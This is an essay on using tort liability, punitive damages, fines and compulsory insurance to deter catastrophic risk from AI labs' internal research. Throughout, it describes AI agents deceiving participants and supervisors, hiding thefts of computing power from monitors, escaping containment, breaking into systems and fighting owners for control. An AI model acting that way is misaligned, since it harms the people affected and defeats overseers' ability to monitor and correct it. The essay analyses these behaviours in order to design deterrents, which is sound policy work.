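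The plan comes from Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants become ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in total. The company did not want the system to behave this way and could not have been sure beforehand that the harm would be no greater.

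Suppose the jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $2 billion. Weil calculates that each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

### The formula

Most conduct that risks a catastrophe could cause several smaller accidents, so courts need a way to divide the larger risk among them. Weil gives a formula for this in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

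S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is all the compensable harm that the lab's conduct was expected to cause.
- EP measures how much the precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury halves the risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury reduces the risk by only 10%.
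- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable injuries.

Suppose a lab uses research agents in a way that carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm, N, is then $10 billion. Suppose also that this conduct is expected to produce five smaller accidents, each causing $10 million in compensable harm and all equally closely related to the larger risk. CP ÷ CT is $10 million ÷ $50 million, or one-fifth, and EP ÷ EA is 1. The lab owes $2 billion in punitive damages in each case, and the total for all five is $10 billion, the same as the expected harm it created.

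### When small accidents are rare

Now suppose the same conduct has only a 1% chance of causing a single small accident, or 0.01 expected accidents. CT falls to $100,000, and the punitive damages for that one accident rise to $1 trillion. In theory the lab has the same incentive as before, because 1% of $1 trillion is still $10 billion. But no lab could pay $1 trillion. A lab with $100 billion would expect to pay 1% of that, or $1 billion, which is a tenth of the harm it should take into account.

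Weil's rule of thumb is that if there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest award that anyone could insure. If there are only ten, he thinks punitive damages are unlikely to make labs guard against the most extreme risks. He acknowledges that his proposal works poorly if small accidents are unlikely.

He also makes CT sound easier to estimate than it is. He expects a company to withdraw a system after an accident, so he suggests that the jury can add up the harm the system has done. In the 1% example, that would be $10 million, and the punitive damages would be $10 billion instead of $1 trillion. The lab would have only a 1% chance of paying them, so it would expect to pay $100 million for a risk that costs other people $10 billion. To get the incentive right, the jury would also have to estimate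 how likely the accident had been.

Internal research is probably closer to the 1% example than to the one with five accidents, because a research agent has no customers to injure and containment will often stop it from reaching anyone else. The proposal still needs an injured plaintiff. If the agents that allegedly broke into OpenAI's own systems injured no outsider, CP and S are both zero, however dangerous the break-in was.

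The proposal would have more effect on the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack had a victim. If a jury decided that OpenAI's testing had carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, and that OpenAI should have expected the testing to injure one company, Hugging Face could claim $100 million in punitive damages. That would be much harder to give up than the couple of million dollars the claim might be worth today.

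Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, raised a related worry that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, without causing any small accidents first. Weil replied that a misaligned system may be short-sighted. For example, one whose only goal is to finish its clinical trial might not try to avoid being caught afterward. He added that other systems might try to escape human control and fail, injuring a few people. But he said he did not know how common such accidents would be.

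He also pointed out that liability can work even if no such accidents happen, because labs that expect them may be careful enough to avoid them all. This argument offers little reassurance about a lab that trusts its containment and expects no accidents that would injure outsiders.

### Preventing the accidents but not the danger

A lab might also try to save money by preventing only the small accidents. The formula guards against this up to a point. If the lab in the first example halves the expected number of accidents from five to 2.5, the punitive damages for each one double to $4 billion. The lab saves $25 million in compensatory damages but still expects to pay $10 billion in punitive damages unless it also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

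Weil's other safeguard puts more weight on the accidents that reveal the most about the larger risk. Suppose a lab's agents cause two kinds of accident, each accounting for half of the expected compensable harm. Some agents crash other companies' servers by running badly written code, and others deceive their supervisors and steal computing power. Preventing the crashes does little to reduce the uninsurable risk, so their EP is 0.2, while the EP for the thefts is 1. The average is 0.6. Victims of the crashes would share $10 billion × 0.5 × (0.2 ÷ 0.6), or about $1.7 billion, and victims of the thefts would share about $8.3 billion, giving the lab five times as much reason to worry about the thefts.

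This would focus labs on the right accidents, but it cannot help once accidents become very rare. If a lab has $100 billion, its expected punitive damages stay at $10 billion until it has reduced the expected number of accidents to 0.1, at which point a single award would take everything it has. Because awards can't usefully grow any larger, reducing accidents further lowers the expected damages. Going from 0.1 expected accidents to 0.01 would cut them from $10 billion to $1 billion, even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same.

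Weil told AXRP he worries that labs could stop visible near misses without making their systems safer. Automated research might make this easy to do by accident. If a lab retrained its agents every time a monitor caught them stealing computing power, outsiders might stop noticing thefts, either because the agents had become honest or because they had become better at hiding the thefts.

### How a jury would estimate the risk

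Weil thinks evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could help estimate N. They would list specific ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was able to do it and the chance that it would do it if it could. If a model had a 2% chance of being able to seize control of a country's infrastructure, and a 0.5% chance of trying if it was able, the combined chance would be 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from every item on the list would give a minimum for N, because the evaluators would not think of everything.

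The jury would have to estimate the risk as it looked when the lab made its decision, based on what the lab knew or should have known, so a lab could not avoid liability just by refusing to test its agents. But labs would have even more reason not to investigate, because a jury could base the size of the award on a study that found a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could do any of this well. He expects their estimates to vary widely and leave out much of the available information. He also thinks labs would learn little from such unpredictable awards about which risks to reduce, and might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

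Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a regulator has to make its estimate before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows that a particular system failed and how. This is a fair point, but a regulator can often manage with a rough estimate. Punitive damages are proportional to the estimate. For a possible harm of $100 trillion, they would be $100 billion if the jury put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and $10 billion if it chose 1 in 10,000.

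Weil told AXRP that juries don't need to be accurate, as long as their errors don't lean in one direction. However, even unbiased errors weaken the incentive if a lab cannot pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but nine juries out of ten award nothing and the tenth awards $20 billion. The average award is correct, but a lab with $5 billion would expect to pay only $500 million, because it could pay no more than $5 billion of the $20 billion award.

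The jury would also have to put a dollar value on the catastrophe. US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to $80 billion. But in almost every state, tort damages for a death cover only what the survivors lost and what the victim suffered before dying, not the value of the victim's life to the victim. If a court applied that rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, since there would be no survivors. Weil doubts that a court would apply the rule that literally, but he wants states to change it.

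### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested a rule that leaves juries less to decide. *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself (nicknamed "foom"), its values change, and its owners notice nothing until it can resist them. The scenario requires many things to go wrong at once, so Hanson expects many more cases in which only some of them do. If owners had to pay more the closer they came to the full scenario, they would also try harder to avoid it.

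He would hold owners strictly liable and set the damages with this formula:

D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and n is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it carelessly.
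- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose a legislature sets M at $1 million and F at 3. A lab's agent deceives its supervisors and steals $50,000 of computing time from another company while nobody is reading its logs. Five of the signs are present, so the lab owes $1.05 million × 3⁵, or about $255 million. If the agent was also improving its own training code, as many research agents are built to do, the lab owes about $765 million.

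Hanson's rule requires some injury, but much less than Weil's, because M and the multiplier can turn a trivial loss into a large award. The formula would produce a positive figure even if H were zero, but Hanson applies it to harms that AI has caused, so it doesn't cover a contained escape that hurts nobody.

Hanson is less worried than many people about an AI catastrophe in the near future. He prefers a rule that would help a lot if the danger is great and impose little burden if it is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, said he could imagine the rule helping if every country enforced it. Weil objects that the formula is somewhat arbitrary because it gives all eight signs the same weight and treats each as either present or absent, although a system may be improving itself only a little. He would accept a fixed formula in a statute if someone found one that tracked the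 actual risk closely enough.

### State Farm, Philip Morris and due process

American courts could not award such sums today. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, have argued that punitive damages should make up for the injuries for which a company escapes liability. If victims successfully sue over only one injury in ten, the company should pay ten times the damages. Courts have not followed that advice, and Weil told AXRP that he does not expect them to adopt his proposal either. A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but legislatures that rewrite tort law almost always make it harder to sue.

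The Constitution's guarantee of due process is a bigger obstacle, because no statute can override it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal car crash. His insurer, State Farm, turned down offers to settle for his $50,000 policy limit and told him his assets were safe. The jury awarded $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the excess, and its lawyer suggested that the Campbells put their property up for sale. It eventually paid, but the Campbells sued it for fraud and emotional distress, and Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensatory damages.

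The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The ratio in Campbell's case was 145 to 1, in Weil's clinical trial it is 200 to 1, and in the example of the stolen computing time it would be over 5,000 to 1. The Court said higher ratios might be allowed when a particularly outrageous act causes only a small financial loss.

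Part of the Utah court's reasoning resembled Weil's. The court relied on testimony that State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000, which suggested that the punishment should be large. The Supreme Court thought the Utah court's grounds for the award had no bearing on whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be an even greater problem for Weil. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages and about $821,000 in compensatory damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, partly because the company has no chance to defend itself against their claims. A jury can still consider harm that might have happened, but only to the plaintiff, as JD Supra explains.

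Nearly all the harm that Weil wants labs to pay for would have fallen on people other than the plaintiff. If a lab creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, the plaintiff's own share of that risk is worth $1,000, at $10 million per life.

Weil thinks a statute might help by giving companies fair notice of how severe a punishment could be, which is one of the Court's concerns. A statute with large civil penalties could also help because the Court compares punitive damages with the penalties for similar conduct. In State Farm's case the nearest penalty was a $10,000 fine. But neither point answers the objection in *Williams* about strangers. A legislature would probably do better to have labs pay the state through a civil penalty that requires neither a private lawsuit nor an injured plaintiff. Weil already suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The penalty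 could not be unlimited, because the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

### Fines for incidents that hurt nobody

Nuclear regulators have imposed penalties for near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse power plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the operator $5.45 million. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal investigation into false statements its employees had made to the commission.

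Fining labs for every escape, including contained ones, would solve the arithmetic problem in Weil's proposal, because contained escapes are much more common than injuries. Suppose conduct that creates $10 billion of expected harm is also expected to produce 100 contained escapes. A fine of $100 million for each escape would charge the lab the full $10 billion, and a large lab could pay it. If the lab were charged only through a lawsuit, and there were a 1% chance that the conduct injured someone who could sue, the award would have to be $1 trillion.

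SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly penalize labs for failing to report incidents or follow their own plans, rather than for the incidents themselves. To penalize the incidents, a legislature would have to decide what counts as an escape. A flat fine would charge OpenAI the same amount for each of its more than 80 losses of control, however dangerous it was. A fine based on the danger would again require officials to estimate it, though they could use a few broad categories instead of an exact probability.

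Trout would have developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, before any incident occurs, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The weakness of this fee for internal research is that a lab could use the finished model in more dangerous ways without starting another training run.

### What pilots report

The main difficulty with fining labs for harmless incidents is that officials would usually rely on the labs to report them. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem for fifty years. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning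 had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the following year. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out about it another way. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

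Suppose a state fined labs $1 million for every escape, but would discover only 5% of the contained ones unless the lab reported them. Reporting a contained escape would cost the lab $1 million, while hiding it would cost an average of $50,000. To make reporting cost less than hiding, the state would have to add a penalty of more than $19 million for labs caught hiding an escape. If it followed the FAA and charged nothing for incidents that labs reported promptly, a much smaller penalty for concealment would be enough. But the state would then give up the fine meant to make labs prevent those incidents.

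The FAA accepts this loss because it values the information more, and the information is probably worth more in AI research too, at present. Nobody knows how often research agents escape or which precautions stop them, and a lab could learn from a rival's contained escape just as TWA could have learned from United's near miss. California, by contrast, is using OpenAI's own count of its incidents against the company in court. A compromise could follow the terms the FAA already offers airlines, including the exceptions. A lab would pay nothing if it promptly reported an unintentional escape and fixed the cause, but would pay a large fine if it hid an escape or kept ignoring the same weakness.

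Immunity may be less likely to persuade labs to report incidents than it is to persuade pilots. Pilots are on board when something goes wrong, and they know that radar or an air traffic controller may have recorded their mistake. The only record of a contained escape may be in the lab's own logs, and a detailed report could show competitors how the lab's agents work. A state that offered immunity would still need a way to discover unreported incidents, such as inspections or protection for employees who report them.

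### Fining the failure to look

Ramakrishnan would also put the heaviest penalties on labs that fail to find and disclose problems. His proposals for extra damages and for personal liability of officers and directors, described earlier, would leave a lab better off if it had investigated. These proposals are therefore easier to combine with protected reporting than Weil's punitive damages, which increase with the danger an investigation reveals.

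Extra damages have some of the same weaknesses, however. Disclosing an injury makes the victim more likely to sue, so the extra damages would have to be large to make disclosure worthwhile. If they went to the victim, a court might treat them as punitive damages and apply the limits in *State Farm*. Ramakrishnan would also let the government receive them, which might avoid those limits.

He also proposes that, after a catastrophe, a lab could owe penalties or extra damages if it had not used a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the disaster. Its officers and directors could be personally liable as well. If one lab had people review every change that agents made to its training code, executives at the others would have to consider what they might lose by not doing the same. They would first have to know about the review,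 though, and labs don't publish all their internal precautions.

A director with $50 million could not pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, but the prospect of losing her entire fortune might worry her more than the company's bankruptcy. Companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so the legislature would have to limit both for personal liability to deter directors.

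All of Ramakrishnan's proposals apply only after a lab has wrongfully injured someone. If a lab's agents took over its own servers and its managers told nobody, the proposals would not increase what the lab owed unless an outsider was later hurt. A legislature could fine labs for concealment even when nobody is hurt. SB 53 already does this for the few incidents that labs must report, but caps the fine at $1 million. At the 5% chance of discovery in the example above, a lab that hid an escape would expect to pay at most $50,000, which may be less than a proper investigation would cost.

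## Requiring labs to carry insurance

A lab that expects to pay at most $50,000 for hiding an agent's escape has little reason to let anyone look inside. If the law required labs to buy liability insurance, an insurer would have to pay for harm a lab's agents caused, so it would want to see how the lab contained them and could insist on this before agreeing to cover the lab.

### How a premium could change research

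A liability insurer pays the damages its policyholder owes to others, up to a limit, in return for a yearly premium. Suppose a lab must carry $10 billion of cover, and its insurer thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year of an accident that uses up all of it. To cover that expected loss, the insurer would have to charge 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. The actual premium would be higher, because the insurer also has expenses and would charge extra for uncertainty.

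Now suppose the lab cuts its research agents off from the internet and has people review their changes to training code. If the insurer agrees that these controls reduce the chance to 0.2%, the bare premium falls to $20 million. The lab saves $30 million a year, even if no accident happens.

In theory, a lab with $100 billion of its own would have the same incentive without insurance, because the controls would also reduce its expected liability by $30 million a year. But its executives may be too optimistic. If they put the chance of an accident at 0.05%, they will think the controls are worth at most $5 million a year. An insurer that thinks the risk is higher will set the premium by its own estimate. For a lab with only $2 billion to lose, the controls would be worth $6 million a year without insurance, so compulsory insurance would make them worth five times as much.

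All this depends on the insurer noticing the controls. If it charges $50 million whether or not the lab has them, a fully insured lab saves nothing by adopting them, and the rich lab has less reason to be careful than before. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by making customers pay part of each loss. If the lab had to pay the first $1 billion itself, the controls would save it $3 million a year in expected losses, a weak incentive compared with $30 million.

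Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs moral hazard. He expects this mostly with rare catastrophes that don't involve a company's customers, because markets do little to discipline companies for such accidents and managers tend to ignore them. A research agent's escape from a lab fits that description well.

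Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that insurers inspect the labs. They could hire specialists or pay an outside evaluator, and make continued cover depend on the lab fixing any problems they found. Each one-year policy would cover everything the developer does, rather than a particular model. A new frontier training run, or an ability beyond those already evaluated, would lead the insurer to reassess the risk and the premium.

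Those triggers would miss some important changes in automated research. A lab could, for example, let its existing agents rewrite training code without review, which involves no new training run or ability. The policy would have to list such changes too. Weil's comparison with workers' compensation suggests how an insurer might also charge for the amount of research. Employers pay a premium based on estimated payroll, then settle any difference from actual payroll at the end of the year. A lab could pay in the same way based on its agent-workdays, which OpenAI already counts. The premium would then discourage the least valuable research, which a court applying the negligence rule can hardly do.

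### When the lab would owe nothing

The main difficulty is that liability insurance pays only what the lab legally owes. Suppose internal research has a 0.5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and controls would cut that chance to 0.2%. If the lab were liable for all of the harm, a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout would be $50 million, and the controls would reduce it by $30 million. But if victims could trace the harm to the lab and win only one time in ten, the premium would be $5 million and the controls would reduce it by only $3 million. If agents take over the lab's own servers and nobody outside is hurt, the insurer pays nothing, so it has no reason to charge for that risk.

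The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on draft advice to the state, argues that insurance probably would not work without liability. The draft had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

California also bars insurance coverage for some of the claims that best reach internal research. Insurers cannot pay penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, as he has sued OpenAI. They also cannot cover punitive damages or harm that a company causes willfully. In 2022 an appeals court held that insurers did not have to cover one of the companies in the lead paint public nuisance case, because it had promoted the paint knowing the danger. A lab would have to pay such sums itself, which is good for deterrence, but its insurer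 would have no financial reason to prevent the conduct that led to them.

### Tying cover to activities, incidents or the whole industry

A legislature can require insurance for an activity even if the activity doesn't lead to a sale. California requires manufacturers of self-driving cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages before they start testing on public roads. The FAA sets the required coverage separately for each rocket launch it licenses, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders, based on how much damage it thinks the launch could plausibly do.

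Weil's plan would also let the government vary the minimum cover with the circumstances. A lab might need $100 million of cover to run agents that can only edit code, and $10 billion to run agents that can hack into other companies. This would involve an insurer before release, but the premium would still depend on what courts would make the lab pay. If victims would win one time in ten, the bare premium on the $10 billion policy would be only $5 million.

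Such a mandate therefore needs a stronger liability rule. Trout finds that insurance works best when victims do not have to prove fault or when the law makes one party responsible for all the harm. If strict liability raised victims' chance of winning from one in ten to one in two, the bare premium would rise to $25 million. It would still fall short of $50 million because some victims would never discover which lab had hurt them.

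Another approach is to require insurance that covers the incident itself, whether or not anyone could sue over it. Nuclear plants, for example, have to carry $1.06 billion of insurance on their own property to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a reactor after an accident. A law could similarly make labs buy insurance that pays for shutting down and investigating after they lose control of an agent. The policy could also pay other companies to search their networks for the agent, which they would probably have to fund themselves under negligence law. If a lab had 80 such incidents a year at an average cost of $250,000, the premium would be $20 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit, even if none of the incidents led to a lawsuit.

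For larger losses, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the lab pays them yearly interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. Each lab's interest rate would depend partly on an independent rating of its safety practices, and regulators could make the bonds a condition of a license.

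Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund a year and would demand an extra four to six times that for taking the risk. Labs would then pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, depending partly on whether regulators required the bonds.

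The bond avoids the liability problem only if the payout depends on an event instead of a court ruling. One proposed trigger is an AI system gaining access, by itself, to more than a set amount of resources. That would be hard to define, since an agent might persuade a person to hold the resources for it. Another proposal is to hold the money until a court confirms liability, which would bring the problem back. If the lab received the money, it would have less reason to prevent the event. A legislature would do better to send the money to the people harmed, or to whoever has to stop the agent.

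Labs could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan for "shared residual liability", under which frontier companies would jointly pay for catastrophic damages that one of them could not afford. If a lab with $100 billion caused $300 billion of damage, four others would each owe $50 billion of the shortfall. Each lab would have a reason to find out how carefully its rivals ran their research agents. But the others would owe money only if a court had awarded damages against the lab at fault, so pooling would make more money available without extending liability to more kinds of harm.

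In 2024, Trout proposed a government fee based on estimated danger rather than likely court awards. The fee could therefore cover harms that nobody could sue over, including extinction. A survey of experts, including people at the labs, would determine the amount. A scoring method would reward honest answers by comparing each expert's answers with the experts' predictions of what the others will say. The fee would work more like a tax than insurance, and it would be only as accurate as the survey.

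### The nuclear precedent

The best-known compulsory insurance scheme is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at American nuclear plants. Private insurers would not offer nearly enough cover for a serious accident, and companies would not build reactors without it. The government originally promised to pay up to $500 million on top of private insurance. Congress later replaced most of that government cover with a pool funded by the industry.

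Each large nuclear plant site now has to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16.3 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further damage. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

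The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer.

The scheme has several features that would suit AI labs. It applies as soon as a reactor is licensed to run, and a company with a small research reactor that sells no electricity must also carry at least $1 million in cover. The scheme also deals with liability. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up most of their defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The money is available whether the operator, a supplier or someone else was at fault.

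Nuclear insurers have also judged a new risk fairly well. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, by the 1970s they were estimating one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. The insurers' estimate was roughly right. Trout, who now works for an AI insurance start-up, gives insurers considerable credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. Insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, but so do government regulators and the industry's own institute, so it is hard to know how much the insurers contributed.

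The pooled layer does little to reward careful operators, because after an accident they all owe the same amount per reactor, however safe their plants are. Trout also notes that the government charged essentially flat fees for its share of the coverage. A pool of AI labs designed this way would raise money for victims but give labs little reason to improve their controls. It would also have only a handful of members, whereas the nuclear pool covers 95 reactors, and those labs might all have copied the same flawed training method.

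A pool the size of the American nuclear one would also be too small to cover the worst accidents. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, roughly four times what the American scheme could pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the American cap limits what operators pay, not the harm an accident can do. Weil uses the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 to the United States, about a thousand times the nuclear pool, as a guide to how bad an AI catastrophe could be.

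A more basic difference is that harm from AI research can be harder to trace to its source than a radiation leak from a nuclear plant. If a flaw passes through three generations of models before it hurts anyone, the victims may not know which lab's insurer to claim against.

### What insurers will sell today

Labs could not buy $10 billion of cover now. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure conflicted. The reported $300 million is 3% of the amount in the example. New policies written specifically for AI pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that more than 60 insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business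 policies, and that regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that in November exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies.

Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI rather than the labs, but they could also weaken lawsuits against labs. An insurer that pays for a customer's loss can usually sue whoever caused it, and has less reason than a company like Hugging Face to drop the claim in exchange for computing power. If policies stop covering damage by AI agents, insurers won't have these claims to bring, and labs will face fewer determined plaintiffs.

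Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing shows how limited the supply of insurance is. The company warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its insurance had not covered the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. That settlement concerned internal conduct, since it was over pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded. Copyright law provides damages for unauthorized copying even if nobody is injured, which gave insurers a large loss to worry about, but they have no comparable reason to worry about careless research.

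Insurers lack data as well as money. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk, because the largest possible loss is too great, nobody knows how often losses happen, and insurers cannot see what their customers are doing. All three problems are worse for internal research, which produces few public accidents and cannot be observed by outsiders.

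Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete records. They covered satellite launches before there was a history of satellite losses, and nuclear power plants when the industry was just beginning. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell coverage, and it can charge more when a lab is hard to evaluate. Trout adds that testing an AI system for weaknesses is much cheaper than testing a reactor. These are good answers about price, but insurers also need enough capital, since even one that knew the exact chance of a $10 billion loss would have to be able to pay it.

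The richest labs may not need an insurer's money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' funds to pay claims. If a law let labs insure themselves, they would meet the requirement without anyone new inspecting their research. Trout would therefore forbid labs to use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have such subsidiaries.

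If the law immediately required $10 billion of independent cover and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil thinks a lab that cannot afford its premium should slow down. That makes sense when the premium reflects the danger, but not when insurers refuse careful and careless labs alike. A legislature could start with a few hundred million dollars of cover, which is closer to what the market has provided, and raise the minimum each year. The initial amount would be too small to make any large lab fear for its future, but it might be enough to pay for serious inspections.

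### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is the closest recent test of whether insurers can make software companies and their customers safer. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it mostly failed to do so. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had poor data on how often they happened and what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. After an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

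Insurers did not learn much about individual customers either. They relied on long questionnaires that often didn't show whether a company had set up its defenses properly, and an insurer that inspected more closely might have lost customers to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security saved little on its premium, like the lab whose insurer charges $50 million whatever the lab does.

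Most worryingly, Schwarcz and Wolff report that after an attack, insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation, and the lawyers sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff later used it. This reduced the insurer's losses without making anyone safer. They expect AI insurers to behave similarly and would rather have governments require companies to report incidents.

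Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed on some precautions that customers must take, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also says insurers' caution helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that even a crude premium can discourage risky activity if it rises with the size of the business.

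The improvements are real but would help less inside a lab. An insurer can scan a company's public-facing computers from outside, but it would need people on site to see whether anyone reads the agents' logs. A $50 million premium from a lab could pay for a full-time team of inspectors, while a small company's premium might barely pay for a questionnaire. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is already willing to have independent evaluators embedded in the company, so on-site inspection is not far-fetched.

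Competition between insurers is a bigger concern. With only a few labs to insure, an insurer that lost one would lose much of its business, and a lab could choose whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. Trout proposes a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the labs would own together. No lab could control it alone, and each would have a reason to want the others inspected. If the labs refused to set one up, the government could make insurers provide cover through a single joint company. Either arrangement would make it harder for labs to shop around, though a mutual's owners might all prefer lenient inspections if they were equally eager to move fast.

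Neither arrangement would stop lawyers from keeping findings out of the record. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that this is a serious problem, and proposes disclosure rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes. His example is workers' compensation. After states in the 1910s made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery also contributed to the decline, but an insurer that must pay regardless of fault has more to gain from preventing an accident than from hiding its cause.

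Schwarcz and Wolff seem right that requiring labs to carry liability insurance would, by itself, do little for internal research. Their evidence counts less against a scheme with compulsory incident reports, on-site inspectors and a single insurer, because cyber insurance had none of these for most of its history. But a legislature that could impose such a scheme could also order the inspections directly. An insurer's main advantage over a government inspector is that it loses money if it misjudges the risk, and for internal research it loses money only if the law makes someone pay for the harm.

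### Proposals in Congress and Europe

The FRONTIER Act does not require labs to carry insurance, but Weil says an amendment could connect the bill's system of independent verification organizations to insurance. He objects that labs would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A verifier could lose its customer by being too strict, but an insurer would have a reason to be strict because it would have to pay claims. His amendment would probably have to wait for a new version of the bill because little of the current session of Congress is left.

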